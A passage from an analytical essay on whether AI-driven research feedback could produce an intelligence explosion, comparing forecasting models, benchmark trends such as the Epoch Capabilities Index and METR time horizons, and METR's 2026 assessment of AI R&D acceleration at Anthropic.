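| Cunningham and colleagues | Today's partial automation | Feedback at about 60% of the strength it needs | How much better AI raises research productivity |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Some tasks always need people, but fewer over time; fixed compute | Explosion in 49% of simulations | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
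| Davidson and colleagues | Full automation of software research, 5% automation in other sectors | Infinite growth within six years | Speed of automation outside software |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | Time people would need to build superhuman AI unaided, shortened by AI's help | Faster than most of Forethought's simulations | Value of better research judgement |

### The first jump and the feedback after it

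Forethought's simulation, built by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Extra speed helps more than extra copies, because copies working in parallel duplicate some effort. With the simulation's median values, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total of 15x.

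Davidson and Houlden also drew on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied a typical speed-up of about 10x in software progress. They settled on a lower median of 8x, with a range of 2x to 32x. One reason for caution is that weaker AI systems would have found many of the easy improvements before full automation.

Feedback adds little to this jump. The median r is 1.2, and the exponent used as λ is only 0.3 because it also accounts for compute being fixed. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency makes progress 3.5% faster before r begins to fall. In a typical simulation, most of the speed comes from the initial jump, and feedback mainly helps to sustain that speed.

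Davidson and Houlden measure gains in years of total AI progress at the recent rate, including progress from growing compute. They attribute half of that progress to software, so a laboratory with fixed compute has to make six years of software progress to gain three years overall. They estimate a 40% chance of gaining three years within four months, and a 10% chance of gaining ten years in the same period. They think a gain of 30 years in one year would require a major change in how AI works.

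In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the speed-up comes from feedback alone. Progress starts at roughly today's pace and exceeds ten times that pace after nine doublings of efficiency, which take 17 months.

That result depends heavily on their unrealistically high λ of 1.40. With the same r, Chan's method gives 23 months if λ is 1 and nearly four years if λ is 0.5. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any initial jump, even though Chan and colleagues expect full automation to add the equivalent of millions of researchers.

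The AI Futures Project expects a faster explosion than Forethought does. Forethought's simulation gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*. Much depends on how valuable research judgement is. *AI 2027* estimates that AI systems matching the best human programmers would make software progress 5 times as fast, while systems matching the best human researchers would make it 417 times as fast. Nobody has observed a speed-up close to 417 times. One developer of the AI Futures Project's later growth model initially estimated AI's boost to software research at only 1.1x, so that model's forecast relied on future automation rather than on progress having already accelerated much.

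### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask about today's AI systems, which still work alongside people. Their test multiplies three numbers:

- **The return to research, about 1.** They assume that efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3x a year, so dividing the growth rates gives 1.
- **The response of capability to efficiency, 6.5.** Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points.
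- **The response of research effort to capability.** This is how much one more point on the index raises research productivity.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, so the third number must be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the speed-ups AI engineers report that this number has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents. The product is therefore about 0.6.

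A loop of that strength can still speed up efficiency growth considerably. If outside inputs such as human effort keep growing at their usual rate, feedback of constant strength s eventually makes efficiency grow 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would without feedback. For s = 0.6, that is 2.5 times as fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that progress can be rapid while the loop is below the threshold, and that a system can cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible.

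The conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on how fast efficiency has grown. If it has grown 6x a year while research effort grew 3x, the return to research is 1.6 and the required response falls to about 9%, which today's systems may already meet. At 10x a year, the required response falls to 7%. But with a response of 6.5, a 10x efficiency gain would raise the index by 15 points a year through better algorithms alone. The index has recently risen about that fast in total, and some of that rise must have come from more compute, so 7% is probably too low.

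Research effort may also be growing faster than 3x a year now that companies spend far more compute on running AI systems internally. That would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. The 9% is uncertain too, since it comes from engineers' own reports and faster coding doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in their note for METR and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also see signs that research effort is responding more strongly to capability.

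Even a loop above the threshold might speed up only some kinds of progress. If a lack of data limited AI systems' skills outside AI research, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without economic output accelerating similarly.

### Tasks that only people can do

Even if AI systems can do 99% of the work in a research project, the remaining 1% can still delay it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a large set of tasks that all contribute to the result and can only partly substitute for each other. As AI systems take over more tasks, people concentrate on the ones that remain.

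The paper derives the most research that a fixed human staff could support if AI labour were unlimited. Relative to research by people alone, it is

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, which is a different quantity from the substitution between researchers and compute. With the paper's value of 0.61, the maximum is about 6 times the original output when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%. Human-only tasks are therefore a severe bottleneck at first, but they matter much less if their share keeps shrinking.

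In this model, an explosion requires AI systems to become capable of new tasks quickly enough and to use less compute on the tasks they can already do. The slower of these two improvements determines whether progress accelerates. Without the compute savings, the laboratory spreads the same AI workforce over more and more tasks. If AI systems use less compute but don't become capable of new tasks, the laboratory can run vast numbers of AI researchers, but they have to wait for people to finish the remaining work.

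The paper estimates a return of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) for new abilities and 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Each return has to exceed 1, just as r does. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%.

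The estimate for new abilities may be too optimistic because it relies on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software and research tasks that AI systems can complete. These horizons have doubled every four to seven months, but METR's tasks are tidier than real research. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need. Both problems suggest that the chance of an explosion is below 49%, though it could be higher if efficiency has grown faster than the paper assumes.

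### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

A software loop that is too weak to become explosive by itself could still do so with help from other sectors. Davidson and colleagues' model combines the loop through economic output with a second loop, in which progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive.

As an invented example, suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software improvement by 0.8%, and a 1% improvement in chips raises the rate of chip improvement by 0.7%. Neither loop reaches the threshold of 1 on its own. If a 1% improvement in either sector also raises the rate of improvement in the other by 0.3%, the combined strength (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these four numbers) is 1.05, so growth accelerates in both sectors. If the cross-effects are only 0.2%, the combined strength is 0.96, and growth eventually slows.

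This mechanism makes an explosion more likely but probably slower, because it relies partly on new hardware. Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches infinite growth within six years, while most of the speed-up in Forethought's simulation happens within one. Davidson and colleagues also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. But Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much they would constrain progress.

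### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026, in a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, that feedback would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid AI progress, but no sudden explosion without a conceptual breakthrough. His argument has four main steps:

1. **AI systems struggle with real research.** In OpenAI's internal data, its models succeeded without human help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, whereas METR had measured three hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its coding tasks.
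2. **People still direct the work.** Anthropic's data show AI systems collaborating on or leading over 90% of research and development tasks, but completing none fully autonomously.
3. **Full autonomy would not remove diminishing returns.** Each improvement would still be harder to find than the last, whoever did the research.
4. **More copies would add little.** Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), argues that agents working in parallel solve many problems faster but are much less useful for solving harder ones, and that these gains may even stop growing.

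Naam estimates the current strength of the loop at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is the threshold. By the same 1/(1 − s) formula, feedback that weak would make long-run efficiency growth only 11–25% faster, compared with 150% faster for Cunningham's 0.6.

The OpenAI data are strong evidence against forecasts that AI systems will work alone very soon. If a day's research consisted of 32 such short tasks, and each succeeded 86% of the time with no chance to repair mistakes, an AI system would complete the whole day's work less than 1% of the time. The data are much weaker evidence about how strong the loop is now, because a researcher who corrects an AI system on one task in seven may still get far more done than a researcher working alone. OpenAI's tasks also differ from METR's, as Naam acknowledges, so part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks.

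His argument about parallel agents most weakens Chan and colleagues' calculation, which assumes that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. It weakens Forethought's simulation less, because the simulation already assumes steep diminishing returns to extra copies. Experiments in which many agents work on one hard problem may also understate what agents could do as a research staff spread across thousands of different problems.

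A gap of 5 to 10 times could also close faster than it sounds, because the strength of the loop comes from multiplying several numbers together. In Cunningham's version, raising each of the three numbers by a factor of 1.7 would make the loop about 5 times as strong, and raising each by a factor of 2.2 would make it more than 10 times as strong. But it isn't clear that all three can rise. The return to research, in particular, should fall as researchers use up the easier ideas.

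Later evidence suggests that Naam's estimate is too low for at least one company. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), Rodriguez reports METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled and that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. But a large speed-up at one moment doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Naam says he could well be wrong and wants better data. Smith, who published the argument, is agnostic because it rests on so many assumptions.

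### Which assumptions drive the disagreements

| Disagreement | Assumption behind it | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Does feedback alone produce a tenfold pace, as Chan and colleagues calculate, or mostly sustain an initial jump, as in Forethought's simulation? | How much extra parallel researchers add | Each doubling of efficiency makes progress 31% faster in the first case and 3.5% in the second |
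| Would a software explosion bring three years of progress in a year, or more than ten? | Size of the initial jump, how long r stays above 1, and the distance to software's limits | Ten years in one requires efficiency gains of more than ten orders of magnitude |
| Is today's loop below the threshold, as Cunningham and colleagues find? | Growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to research effort | The required gain in research productivity per index point is 15% if efficiency grows 3x a year, and about 9% if it grows 6x |
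| Is the loop slightly too weak, or 5 to 10 times too weak, as Naam argues? | How much today's AI adds to real research, and how steeply returns diminish | Long-run efficiency growth is 2.5 times as fast with Cunningham's estimate, but at most 1.25 times with Naam's |
| Do human-only tasks prevent an explosion? | How quickly their share of research shrinks | At a σ of 0.61, the ceiling on research rises from 6x to 370x as automation goes from 50% to 90% of tasks |
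| Can growth explode if software feedback is too weak by itself? | How strongly software, chips and economic output reinforce each other | Davidson and colleagues find infinite growth within six years with 5% automation outside software |
| Is the speed-up from automated research closer to 5x or to several hundred? | The value of better research judgement | *AI 2027* estimates 5x for superhuman programmers and 417x for superhuman researchers |

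## Looking for an acceleration or a jump in public data

Public data consist mainly of test scores and release dates, which can reveal a large change in the pace of progress but not a small one. If today's feedback is as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, AI's help should eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow about 2.5 times as fast, and this should be visible in the scores of released models. If Naam's estimate is right, the effect is at most 25%, and ordinary noise could hide it.

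### Predicting models that came later

A good way to test each candidate curve is to fit it to the older models' scores and measure how far its predictions miss the newest models' scores. A good fit to old data is weaker evidence, because anyone can draw an upward curve through past scores.

Suppose an index stands at 100, 104, 108 and 112 in successive half-years, then at 120 and 128. Three candidate models fitted to these values give different forecasts.

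| Candidate | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 131 | 137 |
| Line that steepens after the fourth score | 136 | 144 |
| Quadratic curve | 137 | 148 |

If the next two models score 136 and 144, the straight line clearly doesn't fit. The other two predictions are only a point apart at six months, so a small measurement error could reverse their order. With AI data, it's usually much easier to show that progress sped up than to show whether it is still speeding up.

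Epoch AI ran this test in April 2026 with eight candidate curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the first few models, predicted the scores of models released over the next six months, then added one model to the fit and repeated this. It also checked whether dropping any single model would change which curve predicted best. Because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, one version of the test filled in daily values between record scores.

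### Straight lines and exponential growth

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no natural unit, and a straight line on it corresponds to exponential growth in other quantities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. A series of models that gains 15 points a year would therefore double its horizon three times in that year, an eightfold increase.

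Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's later estimate for the faster period, with data up to September 2026, is slightly lower than its first. OpenAI tracks an internal version of the index, and OpenAI's figure comes from a Russian news report, ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The last column applies the five-point rule.

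| Period | ECI points per year | Implied doubling of the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | about 8 | 7.5 months |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | about 15 | 4 months |
| September 2024 to September 2026 | 14 | 4.3 months |
| August 2025 onwards (OpenAI's version) | 16.4 | 3.7 months |

The change in 2024 is large, and the later differences are small by comparison. A gain of 16.4 points instead of 14 amounts to about two extra months of progress per year, and OpenAI's series starts at a different date and uses a different version of the index. The public ECI therefore shows one clear acceleration, about two years ago, and no clear sign of a second.

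The choice of scale also changes what the candidate curves mean. Epoch AI fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, so its "straight line" represented exponential growth in hours, and its "exponential" represented an exponential of an exponential. Someone who fitted raw hours could report exponential growth as a new finding when it was only a continuation of the old trend.

### Three measures out of four

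Epoch AI's four measures didn't all agree.

| Measure | What it covers | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Several sets of mathematics problems | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

On the first three measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and to all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

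The trend on WeirdML, the exception, may have stayed straight because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on anything like its restricted setting. The series also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little data to show an acceleration. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress may have sped up much less in work that is hard to grade.

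Reasoning models plausibly caused the acceleration, but this is not certain. Over the same few months, developers scaled up reinforcement learning, let models use more compute to answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning, and a release-date chart can't separate the effects of these changes. The break in the ECI also falls in April 2024, about five months before OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. Either the break date is imprecise, which is likely with so few record-setting models, or something else had already begun to speed up progress. The split also relies on hindsight, because an analyst in early 2024 would not have known to draw a separate line for models that didn't exist yet.

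If the attribution is right, the acceleration came from a new training method that people developed, which is evidence against the 2024 break being the start of self-improvement. A later slowdown is then also possible, since RL compute can't keep growing so fast.

### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizon is the other main public series. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and measures the task's length by timing people on it. It then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

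In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that estimates of this horizon's doubling time had already shortened. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and found even shorter doubling times.

| Source | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Historical trend | 210 days |
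| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days |
| Greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2019 | 196 days |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days |

Greenblatt's doubling time of 185 days for 2024 is about twice METR's 89 days for 2024 onwards, but METR's window also includes 2025, and its task set changed. Most of the new estimates for individual models lay within the old confidence intervals, which shows that small changes in the data points can greatly change a trend over a short window. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, lowering recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably slightly too short. Progress since 2024 was clearly faster than before, but estimates range from about 50% faster to more than twice as fast, depending on the tasks and the window.

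The measure then began to run out of hard tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was two months older. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. At 89 days per doubling, that interval covers about eleven months of progress, so nobody could tell from this model whether the apparent dramatic acceleration was real.

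METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats values above 16 hours as unreliable on its task suite. This limit can hide an acceleration as easily as it can falsely suggest one, because when a model solves nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on how the fitted curve extends beyond the longest tasks.

### The same tasks at 50% and 80%

The required success rate matters too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents succeeded at tasks that OpenAI researchers gave them in 2026. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

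Fitting METR's kind of curve through each pair of figures, with each group placed at the geometric middle of its range, gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

So the same tasks show fast exponential progress at one threshold and near-stagnation at another. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside their range. Still, Naam estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and finds that it grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts.

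Naam concludes that the well-known charts are wrong about real work. The gap in level is certainly large. At 80% success, an extrapolation from the ECI gives a horizon 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks, because an expert who already knows a codebase may finish in a tenth of the time that METR's testers need. The difference in growth rates is less certain. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have delegated different tasks as the agents improved. If those tasks got harder, the success rate would understate progress.

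### METR's November update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is METR's attempt to measure capabilities beyond the limit of its earlier tasks. The update covers public models and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which require research judgement.

Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Judgement lagged behind coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

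Continued exponential growth is not a further acceleration after the one in 2024. The failures on judgement matter more for the feedback loop, because choosing what to test is a large part of research. A count of useful designs that stays at zero gives no trend to extrapolate. It is also poor evidence that models will lack judgement for long, because such a score can stay at zero until shortly before it rises, as happened with the emergent abilities of earlier models.

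Epoch AI found a similar gap between index scores and useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### How often technologies jump

The difference between a jump and a new slope matters a great deal for a forecast, because a one-time gain of four months keeps progress four months ahead of the old trend, while a doubled slope puts it another year ahead every year.

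In a 2020 study, AI Impacts looked for jumps in 37 historical trends, including the height of structures, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, counting at least ten years as a discontinuity and at least a hundred as a large one. It found ten large discontinuities that held up under different ways of drawing the earlier trend. The first nuclear weapons, for example, were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram.

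About a third of the trends contained at least one such event. The rate for a typical technology is probably much lower, because the team looked for trends that people already suspected had jumped. The result shows that abrupt progress happens often enough to take seriously, but that most records in most fields come roughly when past progress would lead us to expect them.

It provides little evidence about the smaller jumps that AI researchers now argue over. At 15 ECI points a year, even the lower threshold would require a gain of 150 points in one step, while the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was about 41 points. Because AI is moving this fast, a model just a year ahead of trend could have serious consequences and still fall far short of AI Impacts' definition.

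### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The model's hacking abilities alarmed many people, and some saw it as the start of a takeoff. How far the model was above trend depends on the measure.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend on the public ECI, but on Anthropic's internal index it represented about six months of progress in two months. He suspects that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and to long tasks with tools. A reader replied that the outside estimates were converted from Anthropic's figures, so the two results are not independent.

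Part of the difference probably arises because some comparisons use the company's own previous best model and others use the best model from any company. Suppose the best model in the world scores 155 and a company's best scores 150. If the company's next model scores 160, the company has gained ten points, but the frontier has gained only five. Todd and Naam both note that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up.

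METR's measure also put Mythos ahead. Todd expected an 80% horizon of about six hours, based on the measure's correlation with Anthropic's index. Naam's articles put METR's eventual figure at three to four hours, but that is still three or four times the one hour Todd gives for Opus 4.6. If the horizon normally doubles every four months, this is six to eight months of progress in two months. Both figures have wide error ranges and describe coding tasks. It seems likely that Mythos was a real jump in coding but little or no jump in general ability.

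Todd considers four explanations: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that make ever longer tasks manageable, and AI systems making Anthropic's researchers far more productive. He thinks the first two are most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests it was much larger.

A rough calculation supports him on compute. At 15 points a year, a four-month lead over the trend is about 5 points. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency. If extra compute raises scores as much as an equal gain in efficiency, Mythos would have needed only a little over twice the training compute expected from the trend. This calculation applies the public index's scale to a gap measured on a private one, and there is no public estimate of the model's training compute.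 It therefore shows only that an ordinary cause, more compute, could have produced a lead of this size.

### Whether later models continued the step

A bigger training run would produce a one-off jump, while stronger feedback from self-improvement should produce a steeper slope afterwards. Models released after Mythos are therefore more useful than Mythos itself for telling the two apart. Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly after the Mythos announcement, was back on the older trend on Anthropic's index. This is only weak evidence that progress has returned to its earlier pace, because the Opus models are smaller than Mythos.

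By September 2026, the public ECI was still rising at about its post-2024 rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no change in slope. He argues that this explanation no longer fits once the chart includes the unreleased models that METR saw at Anthropic.

A jump and a new slope can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's index and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matches it well. The fit is informal and uses few models, but it is useful because a single steep line drawn through a jump includes part of the jump in its slope and overstates the continuing pace.

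### Revenue and the price of chips

Todd also looks at the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. The combined growth rate can rise even if neither company's growth speeds up. OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it.

Suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5x a year, while another starts with 10 and grows 10x a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1x in the first year, 4.9x in the second and 6.4x in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays constant. A combined capability index can show the same kind of acceleration if a fast-improving company overtakes the leader.

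The rental price of chips could be a more direct sign. If software let each chip do much more valuable work, companies would bid more for chips. Rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months in early 2026. Todd treats this as something to watch. A surge of customers for coding agents would also raise prices, even if those agents weren't speeding up AI research.

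### Models the public hasn't seen

Public trends use a model's release date, which may be months after the developer started using it. A constant delay shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope, but a delay that grows or shrinks changes the slope too. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by 15 points a year, and the wait before release grows from two months to five during that year. The models it releases in those twelve months then cover only nine months of internal progress, or about 11 points, so the public would see a slowdown even though internal progress was steady. If the developer shortened the wait by three months instead, the public would see a gain of almost 19 points and might mistake it for an acceleration.

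This matters most if AI systems speed up research, because developers can use their strongest models internally before anyone else has access. People inside the companies are therefore best placed to notice an acceleration early.

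## Working out how much of a speed-up AI itself caused

Test scores alone can't show how much AI is speeding up research inside a company, but internal records might. In 2026, Anthropic opened many of its records to METR, an outside evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

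### How much faster Anthropic became

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier rate each year. This estimate depends heavily on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models.

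*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of models. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other analyses give anything from 1.1x, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9x, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

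When the team included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later growth, so the lower figure would probably be closer to the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores may distort the comparison.

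The team also listed reasons its estimate could be wrong, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Most of the team settled on a pace of about 2x for well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3x or 3x wouldn't surprise them. Some acceleration therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

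### The 80% attributed to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace at which Anthropic improves its models rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2.

Estimating AI's share of the speed-up is a subjective judgement, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's own staff disagree about it. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One employee thought hiring was the biggest factor. Another said AI lets people try far more experiments, some of which they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement. AI systems can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, although staff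 reported early signs of such contributions.

The evaluators also looked for bottlenecks that could prevent further progress over the next 12 months. They found no significant ones in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, they add that their understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as they got more detailed information, and that they aren't confident in the assessment. The assessment is therefore only weak evidence that the feedback loop can keep strengthening.

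The evaluators had expected a smaller speed-up. They reasoned that research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to cause a marked acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. The evaluators' conclusion deserves some extra trust because it went against their expectations, but readers can't see most of what persuaded them.

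### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of the bottlenecks. An outsider would need this evidence to estimate the returns to research inside the company.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Publishing everything might still not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

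The arrangement had other weaknesses. Brinsa reports that the evaluators never tried the unreleased models themselves, so they depended on the scores Anthropic gave them. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The nonprofit accepts no payment from AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it accepts free use of their models. It also needs the companies' goodwill to get access again.

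### How much extra labour a 1.9x pace needs

A formula from Greenblatt gives a rough check on the attribution to AI. The economist Karthik Tadepalli restates it in a post on the forum LessWrong, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026):

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The formula is the σ = 1 case, so there is no ceiling on what extra labour can add. If research compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise 3.2-fold (1.9^(1/0.55)) to make progress 1.9 times as fast. If research compute also rises above its old path, a smaller increase in labour is enough.

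| Research compute, relative to its old path | Labour needed for a 1.9x pace | Share of the speed-up due to labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 3.2x | 100% |
| 1.5x | 2.3x | 72% |
| 1.9x | 1.9x | 55% |
| 3x | 1.3x | 23% |

The shares use logarithms because the two contributions multiply. Every increase is relative to the old path because labour and compute were already growing, which helped sustain the old pace as ideas got harder to find.

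The answer depends heavily on the measured pace. If research compute stays on its old path, a 1.4x pace requires 1.8 times as much labour, while a 2.9x pace requires 6.9 times as much.

The formula describes software progress, but scores on the index also rise when developers use more training compute. Suppose training compute provided half of the old pace, as Forethought's simulation assumes, and its contribution didn't speed up. For the overall pace to become 1.9 times as fast, software progress must then have become 2.8 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9). Labour alone would have to rise 6.5-fold to achieve that. If AI's help was smaller than this, then either the true acceleration is below 1.9x or research compute and other inputs caused much of it.

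Greenblatt proposed the formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By his definition, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its current AI assistance and having no AI but employees who could do four hours of work every hour without tiring. The gain would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. He considered a gain of that size very unlikely at the time. By his formula, it would make software progress 2.1 times as fast with no extra research compute.

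### Tadepalli's objection

Excluding faster growth in training compute doesn't exclude faster growth in research compute. On 28 November, Tadepalli argued that research compute probably did grow faster, and that this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. His argument has three steps:

1. Researchers who produce more ideas need more compute to test them. By the formula, the value of an extra chip is proportional to (labour/research compute)^0.55, so it rises when AI makes researchers more productive.
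2. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, the company should add research compute until that ratio returns to its old level. It therefore ends up with K times as much research compute.
3. The pace rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, with 55% of the gain from AI labour and 45% from compute.

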